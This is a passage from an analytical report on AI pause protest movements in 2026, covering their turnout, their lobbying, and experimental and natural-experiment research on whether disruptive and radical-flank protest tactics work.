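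Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he was open to a conditional pause, four months after Trazzi's group had asked him for one outside his offices. Hassabis may have held that view before they asked, and he has not paused any of DeepMind's work.

The precise demand drew Sloan (2026) to the group's second big march, on 11 July. He wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would not have joined a march on the theme of "AI BAD". In *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups. He quoted the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from groups that opposed data centres or had similar causes. The organisers marched with these groups but kept the demand about frontier models.

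Trazzi called another march for Thursday 17 September, at the height of public alarm about AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just endorsed slowing the AI race (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). Trazzi wanted San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Only about two dozen people came (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

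### How much the protests grew

The September turnout looks like a collapse until one considers the day of the week. The table includes the earlier PauseAI protests for comparison.

| Date | Day | City | Main organisers | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2023 | Saturday | San Francisco | PauseAI | 30 to 40 |
| 13 May 2024 | Monday | London | PauseAI | about 20 |
| 13 May 2024 | Monday | San Francisco | PauseAI | about 12 |
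| 28 February 2026 | Saturday | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug | about 300 |
| 21 March 2026 | Saturday | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | Saturday | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | about 200 expected |
| 17 September 2026 | Thursday | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | about 24 |
| 20 October 2026 | Tuesday | San Francisco | Irreplaceable | about 24 |
| 21 November 2026 | Saturday | London | PauseAI | hundreds, perhaps 1,000 |
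| 5 December 2026 | Saturday | London | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | hundreds |

All the large protests were on Saturdays, and no weekday protest in the table drew more than about two dozen people. In San Francisco, Saturday turnout grew about fivefold between October 2023 and March 2026, while weekday turnout only doubled between May 2024 and autumn 2026. The London comparison is between a Monday protest and a Saturday one, so it exaggerates the growth. Short notice probably also reduced turnout at the September march.

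Turnout at the November march is uncertain. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put it at about 1,000, in a sentence that also repeated PauseAI's description of the march as its largest. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds.

Either number fits Miller's claim in the spring that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance would grow from 300 in February to about 700 by 21 November. Miller called the trend "(very) roughly exponential", and it is based on only a few protests.

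The same rate is too slow for what Miller hopes to achieve. In one of his scenarios, a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a pause. If crowds doubled every seven months, a crowd of 1,000 would take almost six years to reach a million. A LessWrong reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* made a similar objection, citing a forecast that AI would outperform top experts by February 2029. At the same rate of growth from February 2026, a march would draw about 10,000 people by then.

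Miller does not expect the trend to get there by itself. In his scenario, an AI disaster short of extinction suddenly alarms millions of people, and PauseAI is ready with a sign-up page. September 2026 was a small test of this idea. The hacking incidents and the researcher's warning brought in tens of thousands of supporters, but two months later at most about 1,000 people marched. If 20,000 had signed up, at most about 5 per cent of them marched. Many may live too far from London to attend, and a real disaster would frighten people much more. Even so, a campaign can gain supporters in days and still need much longer to get them to march.

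### PauseAI's lobbying

PauseAI UK got its most specific result from a campaign over Google's safety commitments. Google had signed the voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and in June 2025 a few dozen people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking them. In August the group published an open letter to Hassabis signed by 63 British politicians. TIME reported the story and established that DeepMind had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release.

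Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. Miller notes the sequence without claiming outright that the letter caused it. His case is stronger than PauseAI's suggestion that its 2023 protests led to the Bletchley summit, because this time the group complained to a company about a specific practice and the company then changed it. But the institute had its own reasons to press for access, and Google may have planned to give it anyway. We would need an explanation from someone at Google or the institute to know why Google gave access.

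Whatever Google's reasons, the campaign helped publicize a fact that embarrassed the company. It also relied on a commitment Google had already made, and testing a finished model does not prevent anyone from training it, so the politicians could sign without supporting a pause.

The letter also gave PauseAI UK allies in Parliament. In December 2025 the group proposed and helped organise a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a debating chamber where MPs can question a minister but do not pass laws. Miller and his colleagues sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches, and several of the letter's signatories spoke. The group later proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill so that the institute would be told about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. It also started a campaign for a law making developers liable for harm.

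These proposals are far more modest than the worldwide treaty PauseAI asked for in 2024. Miller supports them for their own sake and because they give the group credibility with politicians. This approach, similar to the one Felix De Simone took in Washington, is one way for a small organisation to be useful to legislators who aren't ready for a pause. PauseAI UK did this work on about £100,000 a year. Its funding from the international group was due to run out in June 2026, and an early appeal to replace it raised only about £5,000.

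In April 2026 PauseAI US held its own demonstration in Washington and arranged meetings with members of Congress. No member appears to have publicly committed to anything as a result of the meetings. The British group has at least obtained signatures and speeches.

### Protests over jobs, water and corporate power

Meanwhile, larger organisations with other grievances were using some of the tactics PauseAI had rejected. On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students from QuitGPT and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs accusing OpenAI of buying senators. After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry.

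One organiser, Raya Gupta, told Wilkins that her generation could not count on having jobs, clean drinking water or political influence. She did not mention extinction or ask for a pause. The organisers planned the occupation as one of many protests in over 20 states that month urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech", a larger effort than StopAI had ever been able to coordinate.

Even more people opposed data centres, and most were protesting about something near their homes. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, counted at least 37 arrests in the United States by early August. Those arrested included farmers, teachers and suburban parents, and they shared a belief that elected officials were putting technology companies ahead of local people.

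Not everyone arrested had set out to break the law. Pablo Payan, a maintenance manager, went to a public meeting in Hobart, Indiana, about a planned Amazon data centre. He refused to identify himself before speaking, and police arrested him as they removed him. The 37 arrests are therefore better evidence of how angry people were than of how many had chosen civil disobedience.

These campaigners have an advantage over PauseAI because they can direct their demands at local officials who may be able to refuse a building permit. Winning would not necessarily slow AI, since a company can often build elsewhere. A resident worried about water might still consider the campaign a complete success, but someone worried about extinction would not.

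By October, however, a broad coalition was asking for something very close to a pause. Irreplaceable, founded by climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and unions, had launched only in August. On 20 October it organised a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development until Congress and the public could set rules, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed National Nurses United, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race among the partners. The page also quoted a warning that AI could kill all humans, but the signs in San Francisco were about water and unelected technology companies.

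### Whether the pause groups caused the rise in concern

Miller gives protest a small part in his own explanation. He thinks the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve, with a few people needing very little and most needing a moderate amount. Evidence that convinces only those at least three standard deviations below the average reaches about 0.1 per cent of the population. When it convinces people two standard deviations below, the share rises to 2.3 per cent, and at one standard deviation it is 16 per cent. Concern can therefore spread very quickly as AI improves, even if nobody campaigns.

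In the model, the first of those steps multiplies the number of worried people by about 17 and the second by only 7, so percentage growth slows unless the evidence arrives faster and faster. Miller expects the evidence to speed up in this way, because he thinks AI's capabilities are improving exponentially. He concludes that PauseAI UK will grow mainly because of AI progress, and that the group's job is to turn existing concern into action.

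Events in September supported him. He told Foot that the group had grown steadily for three years and that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". The change was in the news. Louise Haigh, the British prime minister's deputy, said that week that the government should "heed the warnings" of people "at the forefront" of developing AI. The warnings she cited came from the industry's own experts, and PauseAI had been outside Downing Street the same day.

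Much of the rest of the opposition had started before the pause groups joined it. Pull the Plug supplied about half of the marchers in February, groups opposed to data centres may have supplied about half of Trazzi's marchers in July, and Irreplaceable built its own national network. All of these groups had grievances that did not depend on anything PauseAI had said.

PauseAI may have had more influence over what the new protesters asked for. It had been calling for a pause since 2023, so anyone who became alarmed in 2026 could find a ready-made demand, a website and a local group. Irreplaceable's freeze resembles that demand, but it also resembles the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which came first. Most likely, the pause groups benefited from a rise in concern that they did little to cause, and benefited more because they had started early.

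### Why StopAI stayed small

StopAI did not benefit in the same way. Gazetteer SF wrote that the group had "struggled to gain traction" in San Francisco despite the growing outcry over data centres and the risks of AI. About 20 people attended its press conferences in 2026, roughly the number of members and volunteers it had reported earlier.

Stop the AI Race brought out nearly 200 people in San Francisco in March, so a shortage of worried people there cannot explain StopAI's smaller turnout. The march was on a Saturday, asked for a conditional pause instead of a permanent ban, and did not ask anyone to risk jail. StopAI also held lawful events, but people knew it for its blockades and, by then, for Sam Kirchner's alleged assault and disappearance. Any of these differences could have kept people away from StopAI, but nobody has surveyed those who stayed home.

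The comparison is a little unfair to StopAI, since other groups' weekday protests in the city drew only about two dozen people. But the organisers of those protests could draw more people on a Saturday by inviting a dozen other groups, and StopAI has not shown that it can do the same.

Lawbreaking alone does not explain the difference either. More than 30 students took part in the Washington occupation, and 13 accepted arrest in a single afternoon, more than are known to have done so at any one StopAI protest. The Sunrise Movement could recruit them from its large existing membership. StopAI had to find people who feared extinction, wanted a permanent ban and were willing to join a group without a large membership, and Wynd Kaufmyn's week in jail showed them that they might be jailed too.

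## Research on what protests achieve

Researchers have compared lawful and disruptive protest in other movements, especially the animal rights and climate movements. Their work bears on the dispute between Holly Elmore, who banned lawbreaking at PauseAI US, and StopAI's founders, who thought blockades would rouse the public. But nobody has surveyed the people who stayed away from StopAI, and there appears to be no published experiment on how the public reacts to AI protests.

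### The activist's dilemma

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest, which it defines as actions that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. Its examples include blocking highways and vandalising property. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology website Psyciencia. Participants supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme tactics, whether the movement was for animal rights, against Donald Trump or against abortion. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the movement's central cause, largely regardless of their previous views.

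The researchers think support falls because observers consider extreme tactics immoral, feel less connected to the people who use them, and so identify less with the movement. Activists then face a dilemma, because the actions that attract attention also lose support. Their working paper, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, reported that activists were willing to use such tactics because they expected to win the public over. StopAI's founders seem to have made the same assumption.

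The participants considered each protest without the events that would surround a real one. Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same* points out that the public may side even with extreme protesters if the state represses them violently. StopAI could expect little sympathy of this kind in San Francisco, where police offered its members the pavement to protest on and then cut their chain.

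Later experiments confirm that people dislike disruptive activists, but results differ on whether the cause suffers. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about climate activists who either held placards at a peaceful rally or blockaded a property and spray-painted it. The blockade lowered participants' opinions of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for climate action. Joly found a similar result in a survey experiment on mass obstruction by climate activists.

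By contrast, the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that participants who read about extreme actions were less willing than a control group to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax. Support fell further as the actions became more extreme. The experiment is one of the closest parallels to StopAI's blockades because it included an action at an office building.

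These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Nylund's team could have missed a small loss of support for the cause. If it had split its 511 British participants evenly between two tactics, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). A blockade would therefore probably make most people who hear of it like StopAI less, but it is uncertain whether they would also like the idea of a pause less.

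### Testing the radical flank effect

Elmore thought a more extreme group might still help hers, just as she believed PETA had helped other vegetarians. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), Herbert Haines coined the term and found evidence for the effect in donations to seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. But it is hard to establish causation from donation records, since a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning more support.

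*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to read about different groups. Two of its three researchers had also worked on the activist's dilemma. In the larger of its two experiments, about 1,650 people first read about a climate group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, while others read that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

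On a 100-point scale, average support for the moderate group was 73.2 among people who had read about the stone-throwers and 69.3 among the rest. Willingness to act for it, by signing a petition or attending an event, averaged 53.1 and 48.9 respectively. The difference in support is real but small, about 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had read about the stone-throwers would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who had not only about 54 per cent of the time. An experiment on animal rights with about 1,100 people produced an effect of similar size. In both experiments the radical group itself lost support, but the researchers found no damage to the wider cause.

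Simpson and colleagues also varied the first group's demands. Some participants read that Climate Action Today wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, while others read that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. This made no significant difference to support for the moderate group. Elmore had told donors that demanding a full pause by lawful means would make other organisations' proposals look reasonable, but these experiments provide little evidence for that. They suggest that StopAI's blockades would increase support for PauseAI more than StopAI's demand for a permanent ban would.

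StopAI's tactics were also much milder than those in the experiments. The radical animal rights group did block entry to offices, but it also threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Four people sitting at a gate might not contrast enough with PauseAI to make it look moderate.

The researchers acknowledged that their method favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Someone who hears about StopAI in March and PauseAI in October may remember only that AI protesters block doors. Opponents can encourage people to confuse the two groups, and a moderate group can counter this by publicly distancing itself from the radical one, as PauseAI US did.

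*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two experiments using fake newspaper articles. In one, 485 people read about a British campaign against cuts to a university's sustainable catering. In the other, 455 read about an American campaign against fracking. A radical flank made the British participants more willing to join or donate to the moderates. In the American experiment, it only reduced support for the radicals. The preprint that included the office action found no benefit to a moderate group.

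The best evidence from a real campaign comes from *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group. An earlier report of the survey, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, gives a p-value of 0.004, meaning that a relationship at least that strong would appear by chance about four times in a thousand if there were none. The p-value does not measure the size of the change.

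Surveys before and after a protest are weaker evidence than an experiment because other things change in the meantime. COP27, the United Nations climate summit, took place during the same weeks, and the researchers attributed most of a rise in support for climate policies, which also occurred, to coverage of the summit. Comparing people by how much their awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown helps, since everyone lived through the summit. But people whose awareness grew may have been following the news more closely, and so have heard more about climate change in general.

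The table compares the results. A dash means that the study offers no clear result on that question.

| Study | Support for the disruptive group | Support for the cause | Support for a moderate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Lower | Lower in 5 of 6 experiments | – |
| Nylund and colleagues, in Anthropocene Magazine | Lower | No clear change | – |
| Joly | Lower | No clear change | – |
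| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Lower | Lower | No clear change |
| Simpson and colleagues | Lower | No clear change | Higher |
| Dasch and colleagues | Lower in the US experiment | – | Higher in the UK experiment |
| Ostarek and colleagues | – | Higher, probably because of COP27 | Higher |

### What rain revealed about the Tea Party

All but one of these studies asked people to react to a written description. Researchers who study whether real protests change votes face a different problem, because a town with a large protest probably had more supporters of the cause to begin with. If the town later votes their way, the protest may have made no difference.

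Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to get around this. On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies across the United States for the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Fewer people go to a rally in the rain, but rain on one day in April has no obvious way to affect an election 18 months later except through the rallies. The researchers compared counties where it rained that day with counties where rain was equally likely at that time of year but didn't fall, so which counties got rain was roughly random.

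Rain reduced the share of a county's population at the rallies by 0.082 percentage points, or about half. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 points lower in the rainy counties. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of each protester:

1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7 votes

The researchers' more exact estimate is 12.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 21. Democrats did not lose votes, so the rallies probably worked mainly by getting more Republicans to vote.

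The researchers checked whether the rainy counties already differed from the others before the rallies. Rain on the day of the rallies did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, and rain on other dates did not produce effects as large. It is harder to check the assumption that rain affected the rallies only by reducing attendance. Rain may also dampen the mood of those who do turn up, or keep reporters away. The estimate would then combine the effect of higher attendance with the effects of better mood and more press coverage.

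The rallies built an organisation as well as winning votes. Counties with dry weather had about 13 per cent more local Tea Party organisers the following year and roughly twice the turnout at the 2010 rallies. Strong support for the movement was 5.7 percentage points higher in dry districts, against an average of 12 per cent. Members of Congress from these districts also cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that a conservative group used to score them in 2010.

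The gap between dry and rainy districts persisted. If the rallies had only shown politicians what voters already thought, it should have closed as other information reached the politicians. Madestam and colleagues concluded that people who met at the rallies went on to organise and persuade their neighbours. Joseph Miller's hope that PauseAI UK can turn concern into action depends on a similar process.

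### Dickens's review of the evidence

Michael Dickens, the donor who had asked Elmore why there were two PauseAI organisations, later looked for other studies of this quality and reviewed five natural experiments in *Do protests work?* (Dickens, 2025). In a natural experiment, chance events such as the weather take the place of random assignment. Dickens disclosed that he had given money to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work.

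He had good reason to be selective. A critic of *Protest movements*, a broader report on how effective protests are, objected that it judged the strength of evidence by counting studies. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1,000 studies of a useless tactic would produce about 50 apparent successes.

Dickens rejected one of the five studies he reviewed, on the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, after finding that rain a month before the protests seemed to affect the election almost as much as rain during them. This suggests that something other than the protests influenced the result. He could combine only two studies to estimate votes per protester, one of the Tea Party and one of the 2017 Women's March. Together they implied that if another 1 per cent of the population protested, the favoured side's share of the vote would rise by about 12 percentage points.

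That estimate is fragile because researchers may not publish studies that find no effect. To account for this, Dickens added an imaginary study with a result of zero for each real one, and the estimate fell to 6.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. He still put the probability that protests work in certain contexts at 90 per cent, based partly on a study of the first Earth Day in 1970, which found that good weather on the day predicted greater support for environmental spending years later.

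His review does not settle the argument between PauseAI and StopAI, because none of the five studies isolated the effect of nonviolent lawbreaking, such as sitting in a doorway. The successful protests were overwhelmingly peaceful marches and rallies. The one study of a backlash examined violent protests in the 1960s, which reduced the Democratic share of the white vote by about 5.6 points.

PauseAI cannot assume that the results apply to its lawful protests either. Dickens pointed out that all the protests he studied were large, national and American, and that their aims were probably not far outside mainstream politics. The average Tea Party rally drew 815 people, whereas PauseAI's protests in May 2024 probably averaged about nine. Comparing rallies of 800 people with rallies of 400 provides little evidence about whether a protest of nine achieves more than no protest. Tea Party supporters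 could also vote Republican, but voters persuaded by PauseAI will rarely find a candidate who promises a pause.

### The 3.5 per cent threshold

Activists often cite a finding by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth that no nonviolent campaign in a large historical dataset had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. The campaigns in the data were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. Such a campaign can succeed when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, but PauseAI wants a government to stay in office and regulate an industry.

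The threshold is also a correlation, and a movement that can bring out one person in 30 may win because it is already extremely popular. Chenoweth later identified exceptions and warned against treating the figure as a law. In a democracy, reaching the threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient, since legislators often change policy without mass protest and can ignore very large crowds until the next election. The march of a million people that Miller imagines would be only about 1.4 per cent of the British population.

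### The campaign against genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops won a policy close to what PauseAI wants, without crowds of that size. *Go mobilize*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines how they did it and what AI protesters could learn. Its author spent 70 to 80 hours researching the history and surveyed six expert historians, but had also taken part in AI protests. GM crops seemed a useful comparison because powerful companies expected large profits from them and no disaster had shown them to be dangerous.

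In the mid-1980s most Europeans did not know what the technology was. In March 1996, mad cow disease became a public scandal and the first GM crops arrived in Europe. The following February, scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with GM food, but the author argues that they made people more suspicious of it. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

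Several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products under pressure from campaigners, and in June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops. The result was a de facto moratorium on approvals that lasted until about 2002. The protests were often small. In one, activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, a leading GM company. The author found no demonstration in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people.

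A commenter on a companion piece, *Efficacy of AI activism*, doubted that Europe really had a moratorium, since it imports many GM products and grows one GM crop. Both are compatible with a freeze on new approvals, but they show how limited the victory was. A similar policy on AI might stop European companies from training new models but let Europeans keep using American ones, which would do little to prevent the catastrophe PauseAI fears.

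*Go mobilize* argues that the main obstacle for AI protesters was a lack of political allies. Green parties sat in several European governments in the late 1990s, whereas no governing party supported a pause on AI. A country could also ban GM crops on its own, and governments did not see the crops as part of an arms race. Supermarkets had an immediate commercial reason to give in to their customers, but AI companies were spending heavily on models that lost money, so a boycott would have less influence over them.

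Some anti-GM activists also destroyed crops in field trials, often secretly, to make research more expensive. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000, and the number of trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. This direct obstruction was more successful than any by StopAI, but companies also had less reason to test crops that they could no longer get approved. The comparison with a sit-in is also weak, because destroying a crop ruins a season's research, while blocking a door delays some employees.

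The author also questioned whether people who do not rank AI as a top issue are indifferent to it. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of Americans named AI as the most important political issue, but the share naming Medicare or Social Security was no higher, and few would call those programmes unimportant to voters. Medicare's beneficiaries, however, would quickly notice if they lost it. People who support a pause on AI have no existing benefit to defend, so they may need an event such as the hacking incidents of September 2026 to make them act.

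One reader wrote that experts in plant biology almost universally consider Europe's restrictions a mistake, and the author agreed that the scientific consensus holds GM crops to be safe. The campaign shows that protesters can halt a technology even when their fears are probably wrong, which supports a critic's 2023 description of protest as a "symmetric weapon". PauseAI's supporters can take hope from the campaign's success, but it also gives others a reason to examine their arguments carefully.

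### How many people hear of a protest

In an experiment every participant reads about the protest. Outside the laboratory most people never hear of it. James Özden, a researcher who worked on the Just Stop Oil survey, made this objection to the activist's dilemma. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, argued that a radical action may win less support from each person who sees it but reach many more people. A simple formula separates the two effects:

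average shift in opinion = share of people who hear × average shift among those who hear

The figures in the table are illustrative. The shifts are in points on a 100-point scale, and the first two rows use a four-point shift, about what Simpson and colleagues found for a moderate group.

| Case | Share who hear | Shift among them | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flank effect from a widely known group | 90% | +4 | +3.6 |
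| Flank effect from a group few people know | 1% | +4 | +0.04 |
| Lawful rally | 1% | +2 | +0.02 |
| Blockade that persuades people a little | 10% | +1 | +0.10 |
| Blockade that puts people off | 10% | −1 | −0.10 |

Özden's argument holds if a blockade still persuades people, but less than a rally does. In that case, ten times the audience more than makes up for half the effect on each person. But if a blockade turns people against the cause, more publicity does more damage. The preprint on climate protests, which compared extreme tactics with no protest, suggests that such tactics can turn people against a cause. StopAI's autumn 2024 blockades did not get the extra publicity.

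Obscure groups find it especially hard to produce a radical flank effect. If 1 per cent of the public has heard of StopAI, its blockades can raise average support for PauseAI by at most about 0.04 points. Pollsters would need to interview about 8 million people before the blockades and another 8 million after them to detect a change that small reliably. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because people would also need to have heard of PauseAI and to know that the two groups are separate. Friends of the Earth, by contrast, had been well known for decades before Just Stop Oil existed.

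Hardly anyone knew about StopAI's early blockades, so Elmore had little reason to fear that they would turn the public against a pause. She had more reason to worry about the reaction of reporters and Congressional staff, who were much more likely to have heard of both groups.

The formula also suggests that PauseAI should care about what coverage contains. *Go mobilize* cites an experiment by the Existential Risk Observatory in which people who saw media coverage of extinction risk from AI became more supportive of a pause. The experiment tested news coverage, not protests, but it gives a reason to think that a report that explains the danger, as TIME's did in May 2024, helps PauseAI more than one about a chained door.

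Average national opinion matters much less for recruitment. One per cent of British adults is about 550,000 people. If one in 1,000 of them joined PauseAI, it would gain 550 members, more than the roughly 300 people who marched in London in February 2026. National opinion would barely move, and it would not matter much if most of the others found the protest silly. A blockade could recruit in the same way, but its organisers would also have to find people willing to be arrested.

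Legislators are also a small audience, and a lobbyist can reach them directly. A single committee chair may have more influence over a bill than a million people who mildly approve of it. The Tea Party's rallies influenced members of Congress partly through their effect on voters in those members' districts, but PauseAI is too small to have that effect. Its British branch instead asked politicians to sign a letter about one company's broken promise.

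Employees of AI companies are most likely to notice a protest, because it takes place outside their office. They also have more influence over the companies than most people do. In 2018, after 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company said it would not renew the contract. *Go mobilize* raises the concern that confrontation would alienate safety researchers inside the laboratories, a problem that GM campaigners never had because they had no allies at Monsanto. A blockade that a few hundred employees resent could therefore harm the movement even if the public never hears of it.
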